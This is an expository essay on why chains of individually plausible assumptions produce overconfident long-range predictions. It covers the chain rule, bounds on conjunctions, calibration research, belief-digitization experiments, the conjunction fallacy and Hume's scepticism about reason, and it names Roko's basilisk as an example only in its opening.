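# Chains of plausible assumptions and overconfident long-range predictions, with Roko's basilisk as an example

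## How can likely steps add up to an unlikely prediction?

A long-range prediction usually rests on a chain of assumptions that must all be true for the outcome to happen as the forecaster describes. Each assumption can be more likely than not while the chain as a whole is unlikely, because each one adds another way for the prediction to be wrong. People often overlook this and are about as confident in the final prediction as in its separate steps. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this error and its opposite, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each too low a probability and gets an overall probability near zero. A well-known example of a long chain is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future artificial intelligence would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

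Plans for the next few months have the same structure. A couple expect to be living in a new house by September. The seller must accept their offer, the bank must approve the loan, the surveyor must find nothing serious, and the builder must finish the kitchen on time. They give the offer a probability of 0.8, the loan 0.9 if the seller accepts, a clean survey 0.8 if the loan is also approved, and the builder 0.7 if everything else has gone well. The probability that all four happen is the product of these numbers, about 0.40. The couple shouldn't expect to be in the house by September, even though each step is likely once the earlier ones have succeeded.

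### Degrees of belief

The couple's numbers are degrees of belief, which philosophers also call credences. A probability of 1 means certainty that a claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means leaning neither way. As Lopez explains in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, this reading lets people put a probability on a one-off event without first deciding which past cases to count, but it doesn't let them choose any numbers they like. Lopez describes a racegoer who grows so fond of four corgis that she gives each an 80% chance of winning the same race. Given those probabilities, she should accept a bet on each dog that returns $1.25 for every dollar staked. If she bets a dollar on each of the four, she pays $4 and collects $1.25, whichever dog wins. Her probabilities add up to 3.2, but they should add up to at most 1 because only one dog can win.

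Sorting claims into "believed", "disbelieved" and "undecided" loses information that people act on. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, imagines two boat owners who both believe that there will be no storm. The one who is virtually certain takes his boat out, while the other, who thinks it just more likely than not, stays ashore. A forecast written in words can lose the same information, because steps with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 can both be called "likely".

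The conjunction of several claims is the single claim that all of them are true. It can never be more probable than any one of them, because every situation in which all of them are true is also one in which each of them is true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, calls this perhaps the simplest law of probability.

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. The usual definition is

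P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

for any A with a probability above zero. If a forecaster gives 0.3 to rain tomorrow and 0.24 to rain with strong wind, then her probability for strong wind given rain is 0.24 / 0.3, or 0.8, whatever she thinks of the chance of wind on its own. Two claims are independent when supposing one of them true leaves the probability of the other where it was.

### The chain rule

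Multiplying both sides of that definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same again with a third claim gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same rule applies to any number of steps. Each factor is the probability of a step if every earlier step has come true, which is how the couple with the house set their numbers. The rule is exact even when the steps are not independent.

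| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.35. At 0.8 per step it is about 0.11, and at 0.7 about 0.03. The chain's probability drops below one half at the seventh step with steps at 0.9, at the fourth with steps at 0.8, and at the second with steps at 0.7. For a ten-step chain of equally likely steps to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability above 0.93. For the chain to reach 0.9, each needs almost 0.99.

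In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman give the example of drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles are red, putting each marble back before the next draw. The probability of doing this is 0.48. They apply the same reasoning to planning. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs, so its chance of success can be quite low even when each event is very likely.

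People often judge how likely a scenario is by roughly averaging the probabilities of its steps. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, gives the example of three events at 70% each. The scenario has a probability of slightly over 34%, and a fourth event at 70% lowers it to 24%, but the average stays at 70%. Averaging can even make a scenario more convincing when an added detail makes it less probable. If a scenario has two steps at 0.5 and 0.6, adding a third at 0.95 raises the average from 0.55 to 0.68 but lowers the true probability from 0.30 to 0.285.

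### Calibration and overconfidence

All this assumes that the probabilities of the steps are right, but people may be bad at estimating them. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) define a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of claims that turn out true equals the probability she gave them, so that 70% of the claims she puts at 0.7 are true. She is overconfident if her probabilities are higher than the share that turn out true, as when she is 90% confident and right 75% of the time. A gap that looks tolerable in a single claim compounds over a chain. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.75 given the ones before it, rather than the 0.9 she assigned, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.06 rather than 0.35.

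Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked three groups 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The twelve untrained participants gave their answers an average probability of 74% and got 68% right. They said they were completely certain of more than a fifth of their answers, and 85% of those were right. But on the easier half of the questions, ten of the twelve were underconfident. A group of eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence overcorrected, getting 75% right with an average confidence of 68%. Multiplying underconfident estimates gives a result that is too low.

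Trivia questions are an imperfect guide to forecasting, where the answer does not exist yet. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* discusses 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler showing that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. Economic forecasters do worse. In a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, described in the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the experts were on average 53% confident but correct only 23% of the time. Even those who were 100% confident were right only two times in three. Calibration also seems to depend on the time horizon. Researchers writing on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found that the uncertainty professional forecasters report matches the size of their errors for shorter-run forecasts, but not for horizons longer than one year.

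Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every day would be well calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. People can check their calibration by grouping their past predictions by the probability they gave and counting how many in each group came true. Tversky and Kahneman observe that few people naturally sort events this way. For predictions about the distant future, this check may be impossible because the outcomes arrive too late to correct anyone.

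### When the dependence between steps is unknown

The chain rule needs conditional probabilities, and a forecaster often has only separate ones: this step looks 90% likely, so does that one, and nobody has asked how they bear on each other. Multiplying separate probabilities amounts to assuming independence. Without that assumption, the separate probabilities only confine the conjunction of n claims to a range:

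max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ))

A conjunction cannot be more probable than any claim in it, so the probability that every step holds is at most the probability of the least likely step. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure, so the probability that they all hold is at least one minus that sum.

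Edgington represents the probabilities of two claims as the lengths of two broken matches laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The overlap between the matches is the probability that both claims are true. If the matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, they measure 1.7 together, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the claims are independent, the overlap is 0.72.

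The range is narrow for two claims but wide for ten. If ten claims each have probability 0.9, the sum is 9, and subtracting n − 1 leaves 0, so the conjunction may have any probability from 0 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if all ten steps depend on a single fact, such as whether one government stays in office, and so succeed or fail together. It is 0 if there are ten equally likely futures and a different step fails in each, because every step then comes true in nine of the ten futures, but all ten never come true together. The chain rule gives the same result, because the conditional probabilities run 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 0, as the tenth step is certain to fail once the other nine have succeeded. The familiar 0.35 is correct when each step is 0.9 likely *given the earlier ones*, but it is only one of many possible values when the figures of 0.9 are separate estimates.

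Adding premises to an argument generally widens the range of possible probabilities for its conclusion. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study this effect in several standard forms of argument. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all the steps are true can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 for two steps and from 0.5 to 0.9 for five.

The philosopher Ernest Adams stated the same limit in terms of logic. If a claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes had established this result first, in 1966. It matches the lower limit above because one minus the sum of the uncertainties equals the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1).

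In Edgington's example, a student named John reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who tells him he is hurrying to another appointment, so John concludes that Dullard will lecture. If John is at least 99% sure of the notice and at least 99% sure of what Bright told him, he must be at least 98% sure of the conclusion. This follows because a conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises that guarantee it, and the uncertainty of a conjunction is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its members.

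In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion has the same standing as its premises, however long the derivation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. That suits a mathematician who starts from axioms, but when premises are uncertain, the length of the argument matters. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that if every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. Ten essential premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, therefore don't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero.

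Adams and Levine also show that a conclusion can rest on many doubtful items without becoming doubtful itself, if the evidence has some redundancy. Suppose a telephone survey of 1,000 people records 629 Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so ordinary rates of error would make it unsafe. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would hold even if a good many answers were wrong, because it does not depend on any particular one. In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion needs one premise with an uncertainty of 1/11 and at least one of two others, each with an uncertainty of 2/11. Adding all three puts the conclusion's uncertainty at no more than 5/11. But the last two premises undermine the conclusion only if both are false, which cannot be more likely than 2/11, so the true limit is 3/11. A chain of assumptions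 has no redundancy, because it depends on every assumption being true.

It is worth asking how likely each step is if the previous ones have happened, because the answers can guarantee a higher minimum probability for the whole chain. Adams and Levine leave conditional premises ("if A happens, B will") out of their results, but remark that with such premises the limit can sometimes be a product of probabilities instead of a sum of uncertainties. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9 given that the earlier ones have happened, the chain has a probability of about 0.35, whereas ten separate estimates of 0.9 don't guarantee any probability above zero.

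### The likeliest step and the likeliest path

Many forecasters take the most likely answer at each step and go on as if it were certain, instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. This best-guess reasoning makes them too confident and can also lead them to the wrong prediction.

Suppose party A has a 0.6 probability of winning an election and party B has 0.4. If party A wins, three of its politicians have almost equal chances of becoming finance minister: 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. If party B wins, its one obvious candidate has a 0.95 chance of getting the post. A forecaster who reasons step by step picks party A, then its strongest candidate, whose overall probability is 0.6 × 0.34, or 0.204. Party B's candidate is almost twice as likely to become finance minister, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. The forecaster chose the most likely option at each step, but by settling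 on party A first, he ignored how its 0.6 would be split among three candidates.

His confidence will also be too high. Because he treated party A's victory as certain, he will give his candidate a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.204, and if he rounds again, he will predict that candidate's win as if it were certain. Psychologists use the term "belief digitization" for rounding uncertain beliefs to true or false before drawing further inferences from them.

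Multiplying the probabilities along each path and comparing the results identifies the most likely path, but even that path can be unlikely. Ten steps with two possible outcomes each make 1,024 paths. If the favoured outcome has a probability of 0.7 at every step, whatever happened earlier, the most likely path is the one where all ten favoured outcomes happen, and its probability is about 0.03. On average, three of the ten will not happen. A forecaster can therefore be right that each step is more likely than its alternative and still predict a sequence that almost certainly will not happen.

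### The chain and its conclusion

A low probability for the chain is not yet a low probability for the conclusion, which may come true by another route. The couple may lose the house they wanted and buy a different one by September, or the builder may run late and they may move in with half a kitchen. The law of total probability takes account of this:

P(conclusion) = P(chain) × P(conclusion given chain) + P(not chain) × P(conclusion given not chain)

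The couple's chain had a probability of 0.40, and they certainly move if all four steps succeed. Suppose they would still have a 0.3 chance of being in some new house by September if any step failed. Their total probability of moving by then is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58, so they will probably move even though their planned route will probably fail. With several possible routes, the law of total probability has one term for each, provided the routes exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

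A chain that guarantees its conclusion sets a minimum for the conclusion's probability, and the second term is the amount added to that minimum. For the ten-step chain at 0.35, the total is 0.38 if the conclusion has a 0.05 chance of coming true some other way when the chain fails, and 0.67 if that chance is 0.5. Critics who only multiply the steps leave this term out, which is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy. The size of the term depends heavily on how specific the conclusion is. A couple could end up in some new house in far more ways than they could end up in this particular one by September with the kitchen finished.

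## Why do people treat the likeliest step as certain?

Psychologists have studied best-guess reasoning, in which people treat the likeliest step as certain, since the early 1970s. In many experiments, people reason this way even when they have just given a numerical estimate of their own uncertainty. Most of these experiments have only two steps, so they show how the error begins but not how large it becomes over ten steps. Other experiments study the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of claims more probable than one of the claims in it. They help explain why a detailed prediction can seem more convincing than a vague one.

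### Unreliable reports

The early research was on "multistage inference", in which a person draws a conclusion from evidence that is itself uncertain. Suppose an informant tells an intelligence analyst that tanks have moved to the border. She has to judge whether the tanks really moved, and how likely an attack would be if they had. Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a US Army study, describes a shortcut that Steiger and Gettys had studied two years earlier. The analyst assumes the likeliest case, that the tanks moved, and works out what follows. She may then adjust her answer slightly because the informant is sometimes wrong, but she doesn't separately consider what would follow if the tanks hadn't moved. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) examined the same idea in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*.

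Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose tanks would move with a probability of 0.9 if the enemy planned an attack and 0.1 if it didn't, and that the informant is right 80% of the time whether or not they have moved. The probability that he reports a movement is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if there is a planned attack, and

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 if there isn't.

His report therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. An analyst who takes the report as true multiplies them by 9. If she then multiplies the 9 by the informant's reliability, she gets 7.2, which is still far too high. With an informant who is right only 60% of the time, the correct figure falls to about 1.4, but her method gives 5.4.

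Edgar Johnson gave problems of this sort to 22 enlisted men who had recently trained as image interpreters. They chose the more likely of two hypotheses and stated the odds in its favour. Their odds were mostly too cautious, but became less cautious as the source became less reliable, and were generally too high at the lowest level of reliability. The men's answers and accounts suggested that they allowed for doubt by using reliability as a multiplier, like the analyst above.

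### From categories to causes

People sometimes completely ignore the chance that their best guess is wrong. In a 1994 experiment, Murphy and Ross showed participants drawings by several children. A boy named Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. When participants saw a new triangle, almost all said that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. They then predicted its colour from the colours in Bob's drawings alone.

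*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) illustrates the error with a furry animal seen from a distance. The animal is 70% likely to be a rabbit and 30% likely to be a skunk, and 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do. The probability that it will hop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.57. Someone who rounds the 70% up to certainty will say 0.8. Johnson later called this rounding "belief digitization".

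Categories could be a special case, since an animal is either a rabbit or a skunk and never a mix of the two, so Johnson and his colleagues tested whether people do the same with causes. Their participants read about a lake that had lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails kill off both. Scuta snails kill off only the sculpin and aspera snails only the crayfish, so an invasion by both scuta and aspera snails would explain the losses equally well. People usually prefer explanations with one cause to those with two, and most participants thought juga snails were the more likely cause.

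The participants then judged how likely it was that the lake also had a growth of bacteria. In the baseline version of the story, bacteria "occasionally" occur in lakes with juga snails and in lakes with both scuta and aspera snails. A second version changes "occasionally" to "usually" for juga snails, and a third makes that change for the scuta and aspera pair instead. Anyone who takes both explanations seriously should give a higher estimate than the baseline in both the second and third versions. Someone who treats the juga explanation as certain will give a higher estimate only in the second version.

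In Experiment 1, the analysis focuses on the 78 of 112 participants who chose the simple explanation in all three stories they read. They put the chance of bacteria at 51% in the baseline version, 72% when juga snails usually came with bacteria, and 49% when the pair usually did, which is no higher than the baseline. But they had to pick one explanation, which may have encouraged them to stick with it, and they may have thought the other so improbable that they could reasonably ignore it.

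Experiment 2 addressed both worries by asking participants how probable each explanation was. Of 102 participants, 72 rated the simple one at least as probable as the complex one in every story. On average, these 72 gave the simple explanation 66% and the complex one 34%. On the next page, they put the average chance of bacteria at 60.2% in the baseline version, 70.6% when the simple explanation made bacteria usual, and 59.3% when the complex one did. The complex explanation made no difference to their prediction, even though they had just given it a one-in-three chance.

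In Experiment 3A, participants didn't have to infer how likely each snail was. They read that a lake had a 65% chance of containing juga snails and a 35% chance of containing scuta snails, and they still ignored the 35%. Experiment 3B kept these figures and added "about 20% of the time" after "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" after "usually". The less likely snail then did affect the answers. Participants' average estimate was 34% when that snail occasionally came with bacteria and 48% when it usually did, while the correct answers are 20% and 41%. People evidently know that the less likely possibility matters, and can use it when they have every number they need. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants may in that case have treated the question as a maths problem.

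Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), includes these experiments and two more with different reasons for preferring one explanation. In one, the favoured explanation was the one that made no unconfirmed prediction. In the other, participants learned what share of similar lakes had each kind of snail. The table gives the average estimates in all six experiments, in percent.

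| Why one possibility seemed likelier | Neither usually brings bacteria | Only the likelier one does | Only the less likely one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, in a forced choice | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Simpler, with a probability for each | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| No unconfirmed prediction | 53.4 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Commoner in similar lakes | 54.0 | 66.6 | 55.9 |
| Stated chances of 65% and 35% | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
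| The same, with "usually" and "occasionally" in figures | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

The snail experiments have a weakness: the words "occasionally" and "usually" had little effect on participants' estimates. Participants put the chance of bacteria at between 51% and 66% when both possibilities led to it only "occasionally". In Experiment 2, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for an explanation with a 66% chance raised the estimate by about ten points. The same change to an explanation with a 34% chance should raise it by only about five, which is easy to miss. Johnson notes that Experiment 3B may have worked because 20% and 80% are so far apart, rather than because participants had exact figures.

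*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) is the fullest published account and covers eight studies. The favoured hypothesis was simpler or fitted the evidence better, or participants knew its probability. They accepted that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when they made predictions. The researchers attribute this to people's limited capacity to simulate hypothetical worlds, since treating the favoured hypothesis as certain lets them simulate only one.

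### Stock prices

Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, moved the test to a setting where the wording had much more effect. Participants read that a foreign government was considering an increase in public spending, and that the US stock market was "likely" or "unlikely" to go up in response to an increase or a cut. They gave the likelier policy a probability of 83% on average. They put the chance of a rise in the market at 29% if a rise was unlikely under either policy, and at 73% if it was likely under the policy they expected. When a rise was likely only under the less likely policy, they said 30%, although their other answers implied about 38%. A version about the shares of individual companies gave almost the same averages, but the statistical evidence for the shortfall was weaker.

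In Experiment 2B, participants read that analysts saw a 70% chance of higher spending and a 30% chance of lower spending, then predicted where a stock index would be in three months. They expected it to rise 0.33% when neither policy was likely to lift the market and 3.57% when the 70% policy was. When only the 30% policy was likely to lift the market, they expected a rise of 0.37%, but weighting the probabilities correctly would have given about 1.75%.

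A person who names a future price may be giving the single likeliest value, in which case ignoring the 30% is reasonable. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly every participant would have to have read the question this way, since the average would otherwise have moved. They also point out that people who predict a repeated 70/30 gamble tend to choose the less likely outcome about 30% of the time, when they would do best never to choose it. The first reply is stronger. The objection doesn't apply to the earlier stock experiments, which asked for the probability of a rise, but participants in those experiments gave the neglected policy only about a 17% chance. The snail experiment with stated chances of 65% and 35% did ask for a probability, but its wording had little effect. Each design has a weakness that the others partly make up for.

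Participants who reported more investing experience or knowledge rounded just as much as the rest. But they were members of the public who took part online and rated themselves, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. Rounding might also make markets more volatile. If news lowers the probability of a government stimulus from 70% to 30%, an investor who rounds goes from counting on it to ruling it out. Johnson and Hill offer this as a partial explanation of why share prices swing more than the underlying businesses seem to justify, but they accept that laboratory experiments cannot settle whether rounding affects markets, because better-informed traders may correct other people's errors.

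### Too many branches to follow

People treat likely steps as certain, despite the errors this causes, because they can't weigh every possibility. Johnson gives the example of someone who wonders whether the US central bank will raise interest rates. Congress may or may not respond with a stimulus, the head of a large bank may then change its reserves, and regulators may tighten their rules depending on what the bank does. With two outcomes at each of these four points, there are already sixteen paths, and every further step doubles the number. People therefore construct a plausible scenario and reason within it. If they can consider only one possibility at each step, the most likely one is usually the best choice.

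The psychologist Jonathan Evans calls this habit of considering one possibility at a time the singularity principle. It also affects people who are certain of one cause but have to allow for others. In a 2011 study by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, participants judged how likely a baby was to be born addicted to drugs if its mother was an addict, and how likely a baby was to have dark skin if its mother did. The second should be higher because the father can also pass on dark skin, but participants overlooked him and gave similar answers.

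This makes it reasonable to expect rounding in long chains, where there is more to keep track of. But that is an inference, because the snail and stock experiments have only one uncertain step followed by one prediction. They also show that rounding can make a prediction too high or too low. The prediction is too high when the likeliest first step favours the outcome, as with the rabbit, and too low when the outcome depends mainly on the less likely step. With the stated figures in Experiment 3B, someone who rounded would have put the chance of bacteria at 20% when the correct answer is 41%. A forecaster who rounds at every step will therefore be too confident in her own scenario and overlook other ways the same outcome could come about.

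### Why added detail persuades

Rounding explains why people don't notice the uncertainty building up along a chain, but not why they often think a longer story is more probable than a shorter one. The best-known demonstration of this is in Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

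Tversky and Kahneman think people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical one. An added detail can also make a prediction seem more likely by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others to estimate the probability of an earthquake in California that year causing a flood with the same death toll. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

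The professional forecasters in the same paper made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave questions about the following year to 115 participants, most of them analysts in companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and its average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations, and its average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the first covers a suspension of relations with or without an invasion. Each forecaster saw only one of the questions, so the contradiction is between the two groups' averages. An invasion is a good reason to suspend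 relations, and the forecasters who weren't given that reason probably found it hard to think of one.

This experiment is the closest to a real long-range forecast, but it has only two steps. Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 experiment has seven, and is the source of the example in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article of drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red. Participants could bet on that or on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their probability of success is only 0.48. When the choice was between the single draw and getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, most preferred the single draw, although the alternative has a probability of 0.52.

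Tversky and Kahneman explain both choices by anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw, 0.9 or 0.1, and don't move far enough from it. This applies directly to chains, because a person who has just judged each step at 0.9 has the same starting point. This is the only one of these experiments in which the error comes from the large number of steps. However, each choice lowered the participants' chance of winning by only two percentage points, and preferences between bets don't show how far off their estimates were.

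Scenario exercises, which companies and governments use to broaden planners' thinking, can have a similar effect. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts over two decades, describes experiments with them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists estimated the probabilities of possible futures for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had seceded, and for Japan. They then divided these futures into more specific scenarios and imagined how each might come about. This raised their probabilities for many of the scenarios, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and had made the better forecasts in his main study, apparently because they were more willing to entertain vivid scenarios.

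The exercise raised the probability experts gave to whichever future they were imagining, so it could exaggerate a reassuring forecast as easily as an alarming one. This error differs from rounding because the experts gave too much weight to several alternatives, whereas rounding ignores all but one. Someone who spends a long time on a single scenario may make both errors, first finding it more probable because they have imagined it in detail, then treating it as settled when they ask what would happen next.

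### Are these judgments mistakes?

Some psychologists think the conjunction experiments make people look less rational than they are. Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people reason much better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked participants what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, but 65% of participants gave a higher one. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. Thinking of 100 people may make it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

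Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) made a different point, that "probable" can mean plausible or conceivable in everyday speech. It is not a mistake to find a feminist bank teller a more plausible character than a bank teller with no further description. But this ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. When Tversky and Kahneman asked which description of Linda people would rather bet on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, even though that bet can win only if the simpler one would win too. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the answers of the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave numerical estimates on questions about their own trade.

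Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people are judging the statements as guesses, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as likely to be true. Their example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Past applicants' choices suggest a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University. "Yale" is a sensible guess about where he will go, although he will probably go somewhere else. "Not Yale" has a 62% chance of being true but would be an odd guess.

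They measure the value of a guess as

probability × J^(share of the possible answers that the guess rules out)

where J says how much the guesser cares about being specific. If J is 5, for example, a true answer that rules out three of four possibilities is worth 5^(3/4), or about 3.3, times as much as a true answer that rules out none. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools and "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, so their values are 0.38 × J^(3/4) and 0.68 × J^(1/2). "Yale" is the better guess if J is above about 10.

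Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, so there are also four possibilities here. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them, and "bank teller" rules out two. If there is an 80% chance that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the longer description is the better guess whenever J is above 2.44. People can therefore prefer it without caring much about detail.

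This account explains some results that resemblance does not. In a 1986 experiment by Yates and Carlson, 56% of participants committed the fallacy with two unrelated events, a governor's success in raising Michigan's income tax and an Academy Award for the actress Bo Derek. Tentori and Crupi (2012) described a man named Mark who held some of the tickets in a 100-ticket lottery. The more tickets he had, the more often participants ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The account predicts this pattern because the extra claim lowers the probability less when Mark is likely to win.

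Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar idea but thought it unlikely that people would read a question about probability as a question about informative value. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people constantly judge guesses, using much the same words as they use for probability, and get little practice in separating the two. They quote a student who objected, "You just asked for my opinion!" when Kahneman told her she had broken a basic rule of logic. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people reason badly when they consciously work with probabilities, and that other factors probably contribute to the fallacy.

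Their account makes it reasonable to offer a specific scenario as an answer, but it gives no reason to believe the scenario more strongly. "Yale" still has a 38% chance after someone has guessed it. The formula also favours short scenarios over long ones, though Dorst and Mandelkern don't apply it to chains. Each further yes-or-no detail rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so it adds less information than the one before. For someone with a J of 10, a second detail improves the guess only if its probability given the first is above about 0.56. The threshold rises to about 0.75 for a third detail, 0.87 for a fourth and 0.93 for a fifth, so even someone who values detail this highly should soon stop adding steps that are merely likely.

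Treating the likeliest option as certain can also make some estimates more accurate. In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker used computer simulations to compare two ways of estimating a quantity, such as an object's direction of motion, from a noisy observation. The object belonged to one of two categories with different typical values. One simulated observer weighed both categories, while the other committed to the likelier one and ignored the alternative. In one set of simulations, committing was more accurate for true values at which the observer had at least about an 81% chance of picking the right category. It was less accurate near the boundary between the categories, and less accurate overall.

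The observer can't take advantage of this by committing only in the favourable cases, because he sees the noisy observation and not the true value. Whatever he observes, weighing both categories gives the smaller expected error. But if the observation fades or gets distorted in memory before he makes his estimate, a simple record such as "it was category A" survives better than the details. When enough detail is lost, committing early can be more accurate overall. In a further simulation, though, Qiu and colleagues let the observer who weighs both categories use that record as well, and he was again the more accurate. The advantage of committing early came from remembering the earlier judgment, which doesn't require ruling out the alternative. A forecaster who writes down her probability for each step has a more exact record than "probably A", and much less reason to round it up to certainty.

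## Can a belief stay justified through a long argument?

Treating a likely step as certain is a mistake, but people have to reason from uncertain beliefs, because nearly everything they reasonably believe is uncertain. Philosophers call a belief justified when the person holding it has good enough reasons for it. Someone who starts from justified beliefs and makes no logical mistakes can still end with an unjustified one if enough uncertainty builds up. How much builds up depends on the number of steps and on whether the later ones add new evidence.

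### Hume on doubting one's own reasoning

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that even a mathematical proof gives only probability. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people misapply them, so anyone who finishes a calculation should also consider how often such calculations go wrong. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too. Nobody is certain of a long total, so Hume concluded that no single addition is certain either. If a clerk has a 0.999 chance of getting each addition right, and his errors are independent, he has a 0.37 chance of getting 1,000 in a row right.

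Hume then argued that a person's estimate of her own reliability is also a judgment that may be wrong. She should therefore add a doubt about that estimate, which weakens her original belief a little more, then a doubt about that doubt, and so on without end. He thought this process would reduce any belief, however strong at first, to nothing.

The standard objection is that doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Suppose a woman gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and then doubts that figure. If she thinks 0.85 and 0.95 are equally likely to be right, the average is still 0.9. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over his proof, so examining one's reasoning can raise confidence as well as lower it. Even endless reductions need not bring a probability down to zero if they shrink fast enough. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.99, then by 0.999, and so on forever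 gives about 0.89.

Hume's first correction still holds despite the objection, because an overconfident forecaster should lower her probabilities to match her record. After that, however, she has no reason to think the new probabilities are too high rather than too low, so further doubts of the same kind do not change them.

Hume wrote that nobody had ever sincerely held the sceptical conclusion, because after the first doubt or two the reasoning becomes too strained to affect the mind. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. If the objection is right, beliefs survive for the simpler reason that most of the later doubts don't justify lowering our confidence in them.

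### The lottery and the preface

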